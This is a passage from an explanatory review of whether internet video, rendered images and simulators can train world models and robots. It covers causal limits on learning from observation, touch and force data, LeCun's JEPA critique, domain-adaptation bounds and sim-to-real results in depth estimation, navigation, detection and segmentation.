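This criticism has a weak form and a strong form. The weak form is that today's models fail, which hardly anyone disputes. OpenAI itself listed Sora's mistakes when it presented the model. But the next model may not make the same mistakes, so the weak form is no reason to stop collecting video.

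The strong claim is that no model of any size could succeed by learning only from rendered data and internet video. Examples of failure can't establish this, so a critic has to show that the data leaves out information the model needs. Thomas (2025) attempts this for AI in general in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, arguing that general intelligence needs better theory more than data or scale, because two worlds can look identical to an observer and still respond differently when somebody acts in them.

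The strong claim also depends on what counts as success. A model that only has to continue a video convincingly needs to learn what usually comes next, and footage is full of examples of that. The critics' case is much stronger for robots, which have to predict the results of actions that the people in the footage might never have taken. The strong claim is also limited to models trained only on video. Almost every company that builds on video uses some robot data too, so the claim could be true without ruling out any of their approaches. It would mean that their robot data, however little, provides something that video can't.

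### Why watching does not settle the effects of acting

The most rigorous argument for the strong claim is a theorem about cause and effect. Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, proves a version of it for robots. Suppose that a set of recordings contains the situation $H$, the action $A$ that somebody took and the outcome $Y$. With enough recordings, a model can learn the quantity on the left below, but a robot choosing an action needs the one on the right:

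$$p(Y \mid H, A = a) \qquad\qquad P(Y \mid H, \mathrm{do}(A = a))$$

The left side is how often each outcome followed among people who chose action $a$. The right side, in Judea Pearl's notation, is how often each outcome would follow if someone set the action to $a$ whatever the circumstances. Under the theorem, recordings do not, in general, determine the right side, for two reasons.

One cause is missing coverage. If nobody in the footage touches a switch, the footage would look the same whether the switch turned on the lights or did nothing.

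The other is a hidden common cause, something that influences both the action and the outcome but does not appear in the recordings. For example, suppose that half of all cups are heavy, half are light, and they all look the same. People grip heavy cups firmly and light ones lightly. In world A, a light grip would drop a heavy cup, while in world B, grip never matters. Both worlds produce the same videos, in which half the lifts use a firm grip, half use a light grip, and nobody drops anything.

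Now force a light grip on every cup. The chance of success is

$$P(\text{success} \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{light grip})) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(\text{success} \mid \text{light grip, heavy cup}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(\text{success} \mid \text{light grip, light cup})$$

This is 50% in world A (half of 0 plus half of 1) and 100% in world B. The videos are the same in both worlds, so a model trained on them makes the same prediction in both, and that prediction is wrong in at least one. A prediction of 75% would be off by 25 points in each.

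| | World A: a light grip drops heavy cups | World B: grip never matters |
|---|---|---|
| Success in the videos | 100% | 100% |
| Success if every grip is light | 50% | 100% |
| Success if every grip is firm | 100% | 100% |
| Success if a robot copies the mix of grips without knowing the weight | 75% | 100% |

The last row shows the results for a robot that imitates the footage. Half its grips are firm and half are light, as in the videos, but it can't match them to the cup's weight. In a quarter of its attempts in world A, it grips a heavy cup lightly and drops it, although the people it copied never dropped one.

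Neither more footage of the same kind nor a larger network helps, because nothing in the footage distinguishes the two worlds. Yu writes that greater model capacity "cannot substitute for missing interventions or unrecorded confounders" (a confounder is a hidden common cause). Thomas cites a 2021 result by Xia and colleagues that this limit applies even to neural networks that can represent any function.

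Both causes apply in the cup example. Printing the weight on every cup would reveal the common cause, but the footage would still contain no light grip on a heavy cup. Suppose instead that the weight stays hidden and people misjudge one cup in ten. In world A, 10% of the filmed light grips now end with a dropped cup. The footage would look the same in a world C, where a light grip fails 10% of the time whatever the cup weighs. But a light grip used on every cup would succeed 50% of the time in world A and 90% of the time in world C. So better coverage can rule out world B and still leave a large error.

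The theorem is also relevant to world-action models such as DreamZero. Yu proves that under ideal training on the same demonstrations, such a model chooses actions with the same probabilities as a policy that copies the demonstrations directly. Yu accepts that predicting video can make learning easier in practice, but predicting the next few seconds adds no information about actions that nobody took.

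Another of Yu's results is more encouraging for the companies that add a little robot data. Suppose demonstrators always take an action worth 0.5 and never try the alternative. The alternative is worth 1 in one world and 0 in another. A learner that only watches will fall short of the best choice by at least 0.25 in one of the worlds, and one that copies the demonstrators can fall short by 0.5. Trying the alternative once removes the shortfall. Real tasks have far more than one unknown, but a small amount of real interaction can be more useful than any amount of extra video.

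### Ways round the theorem

One reply is that many actions are visible, since anyone watching a person push a door can see the push. This matters because most video has no action labels. McCarthy, Tan and colleagues (2026) count this among the field's fundamental challenges in their paper *Towards Generalist Robot Learning from Internet Video*. CLAP's stand-in actions are one way to make up for the missing labels.

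Lachapelle (2025), in *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies*, proves that a model can recover actions from pairs of frames under certain conditions. The set of actions must be fixed, and the current frame and the action together must determine the next frame. Different actions must always have visibly different effects, and small changes in the scene must lead to small changes in the result. People must take each action across a connected range of situations, and any two actions must have some situation in common.

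The method fails if the actor is completely predictable. If a person always turns left at a certain corner, the model can predict the next frame from the corner alone, so training doesn't push it to represent the turn as an action. The conditions often fail for grip strength too, because a firm grip and a slightly firmer one can produce the same frames. More importantly, the theorem assumes that the actions are known. In the cup example, the model could have a perfect label for every grip and still be unable to identify which world it was in. Experiments have to settle the separate question of how well inferred actions work on real robots.

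Another reply is that people vary. Schur (2026), in *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity*, uses the example of a video of a television that keeps changing channel. The set may be faulty, or somebody out of view may be pressing the remote control. If the channel changes equally often whoever is watching, the set is probably at fault. If it changes five times an hour for one viewer and forty for another, the viewers must be causing at least some of the changes. In symbols, with $o$ for the present frame, $o'$ for the next one and $e$ for the viewer,

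$$p(o' \mid o, e) = \sum_{a} p(o' \mid o, a)\,\pi_e(a \mid o)$$

The effects of each action, $p(o' \mid o, a)$, are the same for everyone, and only the viewers' habits, $\pi_e$, differ. Schur proves that if there are at least as many viewers as actions and the viewers' habits differ enough, the footage determines both the effects and the habits. The method picks the least extreme set of effects that still explains the footage. It can't match the actions to their names, but a few labelled examples are enough to do that.

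This proof doesn't apply to the cups, because it assumes that people choose their actions based only on what the video shows, and the lifters respond to a weight it doesn't show. It would help to have footage of someone who grips every cup lightly, perhaps out of carelessness, because that person would drop half of them in world A and none in world B. Such footage is as good as an experiment, as long as the model can detect that the grip didn't depend on the weight.

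The remaining reply is to add assumptions. *WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026) shows that, for a single step, watching and acting give the same answer if the recordings include everything that influenced the choice of action and people try every action in every situation. Hidden physics is not a problem by itself. If the lifters could not judge the weight either, their grips would be unrelated to it. Half the filmed light grips in world A would then fail, and the videos would give the correct 50%.

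A model can also apply what it has learned elsewhere. Footage of people carrying shopping bags and dumbbells may show that heavy things slip from a loose grip. A model that assumes cups behave the same way will favour world A. This assumption is reasonable, but it doesn't come from the cup videos.

A robot may not need to know which world it is in, either. In the table, a firm grip works in both worlds. The uncertainty matters when the choice that looks safe can cause damage, for example if some of the cups are paper and a firm grip crushes them.

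The theorem is correct but narrower than the strong claim. It shows that footage alone can't guarantee the right answers about untried actions, but a model may still reach them by correctly extending what it has seen. Astronomers offer a hopeful example, because they learned to predict planetary motion without being able to move a planet, as LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss in *Learning Abstractions*. But orbits have few hidden causes, and nobody chooses them based on information missing from the observations. A person's grip is much more likely to depend on information that the camera misses.

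### Touch, force and mass

In the cup example, the missing information was what the lifters felt in their hands. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks this is the main thing that video lacks. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he argues that robot makers are wasting hundreds of millions of dollars, perhaps billions, by training humanoids mostly on video of people moving their hands. He names Tesla and Figure, which both said in 2025 that they would rely on such video. Brooks's company sells wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest in the question, but he has also been building humanoids since 1992.

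Supporters of video often point out that end-to-end learning, in which a network learns directly from examples with little hand-built structure, transformed speech recognition, image labelling and language. Brooks replies that all three relied on earlier inventions to capture the right signal. Speech recognisers, for example, usually cut sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and split it into frequency bands, using methods that grew out of the telephone network. Engineers knew these methods kept what mattered because callers could still understand each other's words. Nobody has an equivalent technology for recording a touch, sending it to someone else and playing it back.

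Touch also carries a lot of information. Brooks cites research from 1979 that found about 17,000 sensitive touch receptors in the hairless skin of a human hand, around 1,000 of them at each fingertip. He describes two videos from the laboratory of Roland Johansson, who studies touch at Umeå University. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, her fingertips are anaesthetised, and she fumbles repeatedly, fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table, and takes four times as long.

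The match videos are good evidence that hands need touch while they work, but weaker evidence that training data must contain touch. The woman had used her fingertips all her life before the anaesthetic, and even with no feeling in them she lit the match. A robot might learn from video what to do with matches and use its own sensors to correct its grip. Jang hopes for something like this when he suggests a small amount of touch data will be enough.

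Some tasks don't need much touch. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who says that folding a T-shirt takes only a pinch, a pull and a precision of one to three centimetres. Brooks praises experiments at MIT in which a person wears a robot hand with touch sensors and controls it by moving their own fingers. He objects to learning from sight alone, which he says "can't possibly be enough" for dexterity.

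The main reply is that some invisible quantities can be inferred from visible motion. If a ball hits a stationary cup, the ratio of their masses can be calculated from the changes in their velocities. Suppose the ball arrives at 2 metres per second and bounces back at 1, a change of 3, while the cup moves off at 0.5. Ignoring friction during the impact, the cup is 3 ÷ 0.5 = 6 times as heavy as the ball. A model that recognises the ball as a 50-gram one can work out that the cup weighs 300 grams.

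Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, tested which quantities a model can recover. They built a simulated arena in which a robot finger pushes objects that look identical but differ in mass, drag and stiffness. After the finger lets go, an object's speed follows

$$|v(t)| = |v(0)|\,e^{-\gamma t}$$

where $\gamma$ is the drag. Mass does not appear in the formula, so a camera can measure drag just by watching the object slow down. An object whose speed halves in one second has a drag of 0.69 per second. When the researchers trained a network to estimate drag from such glides, the frames alone gave an almost exact answer.

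Mass was harder to estimate because it shows only in how much a push changes an object's speed. Mass estimates improved when the network also received touch readings and the finger's own position and speed. Stiffness hardly affects the motion and shows mainly in how strong and brief the force is at contact, so good estimates also required touch readings.

They then trained world models on 4,000 episodes and tested whether a linear formula could estimate each quantity from the model's internal summary. A score of 1 means the estimates are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than guessing the average. For stiffness, a model given only visual input scored about 0, as did one that received touch readings but did not have to predict them. A model that had to predict touch readings during training without receiving them scored 0.43, and one that both received and predicted them scored 0.50.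 In tests on recordings from real robots, force could also be estimated this way after training when the model both received and predicted it.

These results suggest that a model trained on touch data can infer some touch information from vision, so not every training clip has to include touch. But the models needed some touch data for stiffness, and they all also had data on how hard the finger was trying to push, which internet video doesn't record.

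Video can therefore reveal a hidden quantity if that quantity changes the visible motion, the footage contains the right event, such as a glide or a collision, and the model has a known quantity to compare it with. Grip force often doesn't change the visible motion. To hold a 400-gram cup between two fingers with a friction coefficient of 0.5, each finger has to press with at least 3.9 newtons. A rigid cup looks the same at 4 newtons as at 15, so a successful lift gives the model only a minimum force, and only if it already knows the weight and the friction. The reply is strongest for how objects move after release and weakest for the handling that Brooks cares about.

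### A renderer contains only the physics written into it

Simulators can output every force exactly, so the touch argument doesn't apply to them in the same way. But, as Levine described, they are limited to the physics people wrote into them. A model trained on a simulator's output can at best learn the simulator's dynamics, $T_{\text{sim}}$, instead of the real dynamics, $T_{\text{real}}$. The gap between them remains however many scenes the simulator produces.

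For example, in a simulator that leaves out air resistance, a table-tennis ball falls as fast as a steel one. A model trained on a billion simulated drops will confidently repeat this mistake, because nothing in the data contradicts it.

In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun says that the theory of how a pile of sand behaves is still not entirely clear, and that researchers can't derive the properties of many complex materials from the basic equations of physics. He suggests training models directly on observations of such materials instead, which requires real data.

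The argument is sound about new physical laws, but a robot needs to learn many other things. A model can learn to find the edge of a table from rendered images, because this depends on geometry and light, which engines handle well. It can also learn skills that work within the simulated physics, much as chess programs improve by playing within fixed rules. LeCun gives a scientific example in which researchers simulate a small cube of the universe in detail, then train a network to predict what happens inside it. The network contains no new physics, but it may let them model volumes that would take far too much computing power to simulate directly.

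Simulators also avoid the problem with the cups, because a developer can force any action in any situation and record the result. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, point out that watching and acting give the same answer in a fully instrumented simulator, but generally don't with human video and inferred actions. *OnlineWM* (2026) looks for actions whose effects a world model gets wrong, uses a simulator to generate examples that target those failures, and trains the model on them. After this training, the model followed commanded actions more closely and did better on rare combinations of action and scene.

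A simulator could compute exactly what a light grip does in world A and in world B, but it couldn't show which of them is the real one. Developers can partly address this by training on both, an approach called domain randomisation, and a robot trained that way would learn to grip firmly. This works only if the real world lies within the range of simulated ones. Randomising the weight of a cup prepares a robot for cups of unknown weight, but no setting of the weight will make a cup crumple if the engine treats it as rigid. The closed-simulator argument is therefore much stronger for effects that the engine leaves out than for values that developers guessed wrongly.

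### LeCun's objection to predicting pixels

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and now chairs AMI Labs, often appears among the critics of video generators. His objection differs from the others because he rejects training a model to predict every pixel but thinks video is excellent to learn from. He told Manyika that he worked on video for years because he believes "if we can do video, we can do everything".

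LeCun points out that a language model can't know which word comes next, but it can give every word a probability because the number of words is limited. A model can't do the same for every possible image. Even a greyscale picture of 64 by 64 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has 256 to the power of 4,096 possible versions, a number with almost 10,000 digits. Most of the differences between these versions are details that nobody could predict, such as the exact position of each leaf on a tree in the wind. He argues that forcing a model to predict such details teaches it little about how the world works.

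He compares his alternative to what scientists do. The gas law $PV = nRT$ predicts the pressure of a gas from its temperature, volume and quantity, and ignores the position and speed of every molecule. LeCun wants models to find such summaries for themselves. In his design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), one network, $E$, turns a frame into a summary. Another, $P$, predicts the summary of a later frame. In simplified form, training reduces the error

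$$\lVert P(E(x_{\text{now}})) - E(x_{\text{later}}) \rVert^2$$

V-JEPA 2, a latent predictive model from Meta, LeCun's former employer, belongs to this family. Such a model can make perfect predictions without learning anything if $E$ gives every frame the same summary. In lecture slides, LeCun (2026) lists ways to prevent this, including extra training terms that keep as much information as possible in the summary.

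LeCun's view is compatible with large-scale training on video, since he does not claim that video lacks the necessary information. But he wants world models to take actions into account and thinks they should improve through experiment. He told Manyika about babies of around eight months who repeatedly throw their toys off a high chair and watch them fall. A machine could do something similar by choosing actions whose results it is unsure of and then correcting itself.

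In his slides, he claims that generative models built on tokens "simply do not work" with continuous, noisy data like video, which is more than his argument supports. Video generators can produce one plausible frame without listing the probability of every possible frame, as interactive systems such as Genie show. Whether what they generate is physically correct is a separate question that can be answered by testing their predictions.

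Summaries also carry a risk, because the model may throw away something important. Tan and colleagues trained JEPA world models. In one setting, a model that predicted only the next step kept almost no usable record of where the object was, scoring 0.05. When it also had to predict 4 and 16 steps ahead, the score rose to 0.90. With a weaker version of the term that prevents cheating, the gap was much smaller, 0.85 against 0.99. So the design can work, but what the model keeps depends heavily on how developers train it.

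Predicting summaries doesn't help with the cups either, because the videos from world A and world B are identical frame by frame, and so are any summaries of them. Similarly, Tan and colleagues' vision-only model didn't capture stiffness because the frames contained hardly any trace of it. LeCun's design may make better use of what video contains, but a robot would still have to get the rest of the information by acting.

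## Whether models trained on rendered images work on photographs

Rendered data is most likely to work when a model only has to locate and name objects, because an image shows where a cup is but not how much it weighs. The main obstacle is the appearance gap, the difference between how rendered images and photographs look.

### A limit on the error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a model can do when it moves from one kind of data to another. The proof covers yes-or-no questions, such as whether a picture shows a pedestrian. If a model $h$ learns from rendered images and then has to work on photographs,

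$$\varepsilon_{\text{real}}(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_{\text{rendered}}(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d + \lambda$$

plus a small allowance for estimating $d$ from a limited number of images.

The term $\varepsilon_{\text{rendered}}(h)$ is the share of rendered images that the model gets wrong.

Two models give different answers on some fraction of rendered images and on some fraction of photographs. The divergence $d$ is twice the largest difference between these two fractions for any pair of models that the training method could produce.

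The joint error $\lambda$ is the lowest sum of error on rendered images and error on photographs that any single model could reach. It is large if the labels conflict. For example, if cyclists are labelled as pedestrians in a game's images but not in the photographs, no model can match both sets of labels.

Suppose a model gets 3% of rendered images wrong and half the divergence is 10%. Suppose also that the best joint model gets 2% of rendered images and 3% of photographs wrong, so $\lambda$ is 5%. Whenever the two models disagree, one of them is wrong, so they disagree on at most 3% + 2% = 5% of rendered images. Their disagreement rate on photographs can be at most 10 points higher, or 15%. The joint model is wrong on 3% of photographs, so the trained model is wrong on at most 15% + 3% = 18%. This is the sum of the trained model's error on rendered images (3%), half the divergence (10%)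 and $\lambda$ (5%).

This is an upper limit on the error, because each step assumes the worst. The real error could be 18% or 3%. With large networks the limit is often useless. For example, the training method might be able to produce one model that answers "yes" to every photograph and "no" to every rendered image, and another that always answers "no". They disagree on every photograph and on no rendered image, so half the divergence is 100%. Levine expects large networks to be able to tell the two sources apart, but a network that can do this may still recognise pedestrians well in both.

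The bound is more useful as a guide to what a developer can fix and measure. A developer can estimate the divergence from unlabelled pictures, but needs some labelled photographs to measure the joint error. Ben-David and colleagues conclude that if the joint error is large, training on the first kind of data alone can't be expected to produce a good model for the second.

### Depth from one picture or two

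Rendered data works very well for training models to estimate depth, the distance from the camera to each point in a picture. One reason is that a rendering engine's depth labels are exact, while laser scanners and depth cameras often give sparse or noisy measurements.

In *Depth Anything 3*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) took DINOv2, a network pretrained on a very large number of unlabelled photographs, and trained it to estimate depth from single images using twenty collections that they class as synthetic, including a successor to Virtual KITTI. On photographs, the model put 97.2% of pixels within 25% of the correct distance for street scenes from the KITTI benchmark, 97.9% for the indoor NYU benchmark and 99.8% for ETH3D, which has both indoor and outdoor scenes. Its lowest score, 81.4%, was on Sintel, a rendered animated film.

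They then used this model, the teacher, to estimate depth in unlabelled photographs, and trained a second model, the student, on those estimates. This has become a common way to bring real images into training. According to *UDPNet* (2026), a paper on removing haze from pictures, the previous version of Depth Anything used 62 million photographs in this way. *EfficientDepth* (2025) gives the usual reason, which is that rendered images teach fine detail but a model trained only on them may generalise poorly, so it adapts to real scenes mainly by training on the photographs.

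Training on photographs with estimated depth seems to have mattered less for Depth Anything 3. The student scored within one point of the teacher on all five benchmarks, so most of the transfer had already happened before this step. More varied rendered data helped. When Lin and colleagues replaced the previous version's collections with their own larger set, the teacher's average score on five real benchmarks rose from 91.9% to 92.9%, and training at several resolutions raised it to 93.8%.

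These scores are for relative depth, which covers the proportions of a scene but not its size in metres. To estimate distances in metres, Lin and colleagues trained a separate model on 14 datasets with real measurements. Using the teacher's estimates as labels gave that model sharper edges, but on KITTI it lowered the share of pixels within 25% of the measured distance from 96.5% to 94.7%.

Two cameras side by side can measure distance because a nearby object shifts more between the two views than a distant one. If the cameras are 10 centimetres apart and have a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an object 2 metres away shifts by 50 pixels and one 4 metres away by 25. This geometry is the same in rendered images as in photographs, so a stereo network mostly has to learn to match points between two pictures.

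*FoundationStereo* (Wen, Trepte and colleagues, 2025) rendered a million stereo pairs, varying the lighting, the objects and the distance between the cameras. When an early version of the network got more than 60% of the pixels in a scene wrong, the team treated the scene as ambiguous and replaced it. They tested the final network on real benchmarks it had not trained on. On the indoor Middlebury benchmark, its matches were off by more than two pixels for 1.1% of pixels, compared with 7.5% for the best rival, which was also allowed to train on any data except the test benchmarks. Trained only on an older rendered set of 40,000 pairs, the same network got 5.5% wrong. More and better rendered data therefore made a large difference, although the full training mix also included about 2,000 real pairs.

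Real data from the setting where a network will be used still helps. On ETH3D's official test, further training that included the benchmark's own real image pairs cut the share of pixels with errors above one pixel from 1.52% to 0.26%.

According to *What Makes Good Synthetic Training Data for Zero-Shot Stereo Matching?* (2025), training on one carefully designed rendered dataset gave better results on unfamiliar benchmarks than training on many widely used datasets combined. *Boosting Zero-shot Stereo Matching using Large-scale Mixed Images Sources* (2025) addresses the shortage of labelled real stereo pairs by using estimated depth to make pairs from single photographs.

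### Finding the way through a building

In *Synthetic vs. Real Training Data for Visual Navigation*, Suomela, Kuruppu Arachchige and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the same navigation policy on real and on simulated data. A person drives a wheeled robot along a route while it takes a picture every five seconds. The robot must then repeat the route by heading for the place where each picture was taken, in order. The researchers tested every version three times on each of 21 real indoor routes.

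| Training data | Successful runs on the real robot |
|---|---|
| 1.2 million real frames | 44% |
| 1.2 million simulated frames | 22% |
| 12 million simulated frames | 75% |

Real frames were more useful than the same number of simulated frames, just as real demonstrations were in *Real2Render2Real*. But simulated frames cost almost nothing, and training on ten times as many of them gave better results than training on the real data. Suomela and colleagues accept that 12 million real frames might have done as well, though nobody has a dataset that large for this task.

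Simulation had another advantage besides the number of frames. The half-trained policy could drive and make mistakes, such as drifting off the route, while a program that knew the shortest path recorded what it should have done at each moment. A policy trained on 12 million frames without this practice succeeded in 23% of real runs, against 80% with it. In simulation the two succeeded in 87% and 91% of runs, so testing only there would have missed the difference. The real recordings couldn't provide such corrections, so the comparison reflects a difference in training method as well as in images.

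### Object detection

Object detectors, which draw a box around each object and name it, lose more performance when they move from rendered images to photographs. In their review *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) attribute the loss to differences in object appearance, lighting, weather, camera characteristics, background clutter and scene layout. Rendered images also tend to vary less in fine texture. A detector must both locate and name each object, and a change of scene can affect the two tasks differently.

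Hofmeijer and colleagues report that several studies found variety more useful than realism. More realistic images do not always improve robot training either, and perfect rendering can hurt performance when developers mix simulated and real recordings, as the next section explains.

In *Sim-to-Real Fruit Detection Using Synthetic Data*, Hutter-Mironovova (2026) ran a controlled comparison at the robot maker Yaskawa. She trained the same detector design on photographs, rendered images or both to find seven kinds of fruit. The scores below are mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the detector finds more of the fruit with fewer false alarms. A predicted box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half the total area the two cover.

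| Training images | Plastic fruit, same background as the training photographs | Real fruit, new background |
|---|---|---|
| 50 photographs | 0.978 | 0.748 |
| 100 photographs | 0.983 | 0.703 |
| 1,000 rendered | 0.626 | 0.565 |
| 5,000 rendered | 0.656 | 0.510 |
| 5,000 rendered, then 50 photographs | 0.975 | 0.737 |
| 1,000 rendered, then 100 photographs | 0.983 | 0.743 |

A detector trained on 50 photographs outperformed one trained on 5,000 rendered images in both tests. The first test favours the photographs because they show the same plastic fruit on the same background as the test images. In the second, the detector trained on rendered images lost 0.15 points and the one trained on photographs lost 0.23, but it still scored much higher.

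In Hutter-Mironovova's tests, 50 photographs did just as well without any rendered images, so her results don't really support her conclusion that rendered images can substantially reduce the need to label photographs. Only one mixture of photographs and rendered images did clearly better than the same photographs alone, scoring 0.743 against 0.703 on real fruit, and with 100 test images a difference that small could be chance. Switching to a newer detector design raised the score from 0.748 to 0.804, a bigger gain than any from adding rendered images.

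The rendered images may not have been very good, since she used 3D fruit models from a public website. Her result shows that a modest simulation effort can be less useful than an afternoon of taking photographs, but it doesn't show how useful a million varied rendered scenes would be.

Adding a few photographs to rendered training data often helps a great deal, but Hofmeijer and colleagues consider the reason an open question. The photographs may reduce a model's reliance on shortcuts, which are clues that work only in rendered images. Hofmeijer and colleagues also cite evidence that detectors trained on photographs differ from those trained on rendered images mainly in their later layers, which combine simple features into objects. If so, a few photographs may be enough to adjust those layers.

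Ben-David and colleagues' theory supplies part of an answer. If the photographs have a weight $\alpha$ in training and the rendered images $1-\alpha$, the combined error can differ from the real error by at most

$$(1-\alpha)\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\,d + \lambda\right)$$

In the earlier example, the possible difference is 15 points, and giving photographs half the weight cuts it to 7.5. But if a handful of photographs gets too much weight, the model may fit the peculiarities of those pictures.

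Hofmeijer and colleagues also doubt that the gap can ever close completely, because some real variation is unpredictable. That is probably true, but it also applies to models trained on photographs. The fruit detector trained on photographs did much worse when the background changed.

### Streets learned from a video game

The longest record of progress comes from street scenes, where a model labels every pixel as road, car, pedestrian and so on. Researchers still train models on the Grand Theft Auto V frames that Richter and colleagues labelled in 2016, then test them on photographs of real streets. The usual score divides the overlap between a class's predicted and true pixels by the total area they cover together, then averages the result over 19 classes.

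On Cityscapes, a set of photographs of city streets, a method from 2019 scored 31.8 out of 100. By 2024 a newer type of network had reached 55.3, and that year methods built on large pretrained models such as CLIP and DINOv2 reached 68.9. Progress has since slowed. Bai, Zhuge and colleagues (2026) report the latest result, 71.3, in *Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation*, which is only 0.06 points above the best of 2025.

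Bai and colleagues also trained their method on Cityscapes photographs and tested it on two other sets of real street scenes, which allows a comparison with training on game images.

| Method | Test photographs | Trained on the game | Trained on Cityscapes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | BDD100K | 32.7 | 49.2 | 16.5 |
| 2019 | Mapillary | 33.9 | 56.3 | 22.4 |
| 2026 | BDD100K | 62.5 | 67.6 | 5.1 |
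| 2026 | Mapillary | 72.0 | 78.5 | 6.5 |

The gap between models trained on game frames and models trained on photographs has shrunk by about 70%. Photographs still give better results, even though Cityscapes has only 2,975 training photographs and the game provides almost 25,000 frames.

The game frames are the same ones that researchers used in 2019. All of the improvement since then has come from the models.

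### What photographs contribute before training starts

Because DINOv2 and CLIP learned from such varied photographs, they turn a photographed car and a rendered car into similar sets of numbers, called features. Bai and colleagues freeze both models, so training on the game changes only the layers that turn features into labels. This gives the network less opportunity to become dependent on how the game draws asphalt.

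Freezing features limits the models that training can produce, so the divergence term in the bound can only shrink or stay the same. The joint error may rise, however, if the frozen features lack something the task needs.

FoundationStereo uses frozen features from Depth Anything V2. In a smaller-scale experiment, Wen and colleagues found that 1.97% of pixels were wrong on Middlebury with those features frozen, and 3.94% when training on rendered images could alter them. This fits Levine's worry that a capable network will adapt to the peculiarities of a substitute. Replacing the small version of the frozen model with the large one reduced the error from 2.22% to 1.97%, whereas his argument might suggest that larger networks transfer worse. This comparison isn't a full test of his argument, because the frozen part never learned from the rendered images.

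Freezing a network doesn't help if its features are poor. Suomela and colleagues' successful policy used a small network trained to imitate several large vision models, including CLIP and DINOv2. Replacing it with a frozen network trained only to classify ImageNet pictures cut success on the real robot from 80% to 13%. Broad pretraining also seems to be enough for depth estimation. According to *DINOv3* (2025), adding a depth estimator trained only on rendered images to the frozen DINOv3 network gave state-of-the-art results on five real-world benchmarks.

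These results all depend partly on real-world data. The rendered images supply the labels, but much of the models' knowledge of what the world looks like comes from photographs. Even Hutter-Mironovova's "synthetic-only" detectors started from a network trained on labelled photographs. In Suomela and colleagues' simulator, the virtual buildings were 3D scans of real ones.

This matters less to the optimists than it might seem, because they rely on internet images as well as rendered ones. The evidence supports them on depth estimation, since DINOv2 was trained on photographs without labels, but the evidence is weaker for detection.

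### Repainting a simulation

*RoboRender* (Huang, Ai and colleagues, 2026) used a video generator to make simulated robot recordings look real. A planning program performs a task in a simulator, which records the movements, the distance to every surface and images of the robot arm. The generator uses the distances, the images and a written description of the scene to produce a realistic video. The video keeps the same shapes and movements, so the simulator's record of the movements still provides the correct action for each frame. The researchers then trained the policy π0.5 on the videos and ran it on real robots.

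Over eight tasks with ten attempts each, the policy trained on the repainted videos succeeded 71% of the time. It succeeded 10% of the time when trained on the simulator's own images, and 20% when domain randomisation varied their textures and lighting.

Part of this advantage came from clutter. For the pick-and-place tasks on their main robot arm, Huang and colleagues used the generator to add objects that were never in the simulation, then put stray objects on the table in the real tests. The policies trained on raw and randomised renders had not trained with clutter. Without stray objects, success on these tasks was 48% for raw renders, 70% for randomised ones and 80% for repainted ones, so repainting's advantage over randomisation was much smaller.

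The drawer and fridge tasks give better evidence that appearance matters. The policy trained on repainted videos opened the drawer in 90% of attempts and the fridge in 70%, while the other two policies never succeeded. The handles looked much like the doors they were attached to, so the robot had to notice fine visual detail. Repainting each simulated movement more than once also helped. With half the simulated movements, average success on the opening tasks rose from 0% with one video per movement to 65% with two.

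RoboRender also depends on real data. Huang and colleagues adapted the generator using about 130,000 clips of real robots, and π0.5 had already learned from real robots. When they used two general-purpose video generators instead, the best result was 30% on the drawer and 0% on the fridge. However, the policy succeeded in 70% of attempts on two robots that were not in the clips. The method changes only what the robot sees, so errors in the simulator's physics remain. Huang and colleagues say soft objects are especially difficult.

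### A test that would settle it

All of these experiments used photographs at some stage, so they can't show whether rendered images alone would be enough. Researchers could test this by training four copies of one network. Two would start from features learned only from rendered images, and two from features learned only from photographs. One network in each pair would then learn the task from labelled rendered images, and the other from labelled photographs. The researchers would test all four on photographs of places that appear in none of the training data, then repeat the experiment with larger networks and more varied rendered images.

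If the network trained without photographs caught up with the other three as the rendered data grew, rendered data alone would be enough for that task. If its error instead levelled off above theirs, photographs would be contributing something that rendering engines leave out. Stereo matching would be a good first test, because a million rendered pairs already exist and the task depends heavily on geometry. A failure there would make success in detection less likely, because detection depends more on appearance.

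## Whether skills learned in simulated physics work on real robots

A robot that correctly locates a mug in its camera image can still drop it if it trained in a simulator with the wrong friction. Better rendering doesn't fix this error, which is part of the dynamics gap. That gap harms some skills much more than others.

### Why walking transfers more easily than handling objects

According to *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, walking policies trained entirely in simulation now routinely work on real legged robots. Policies for handling objects usually also need some real-world data.

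Part of the reason is how simulators handle contact. Two rigid bodies that touch push on each other without overlapping, but this is awkward to compute exactly. MuJoCo, a widely used physics engine, lets bodies sink slightly into each other to keep the calculation smooth. The overlap barely changes a step when a foot lands on a floor, but it can let a peg slide into a tight hole where a real one would jam, so the robot never practises freeing it. Training can also lead a policy to rely on such errors. *Physical AI* recommends replaying some successful attempts with a smaller time step and discarding any behaviour that stops working.

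Friction also matters less for walking than for gripping. A walking robot's weight presses its feet onto the ground, and a foot slips only if the sideways force on it exceeds the friction coefficient times the downward force. If the robot's gait keeps the sideways force below a fifth of the downward force, its feet won't slip on any floor with a coefficient above 0.2, so its simulator doesn't need the exact value. A gripper has to choose how hard to press, and pressing too hard can be as bad as pressing too lightly.

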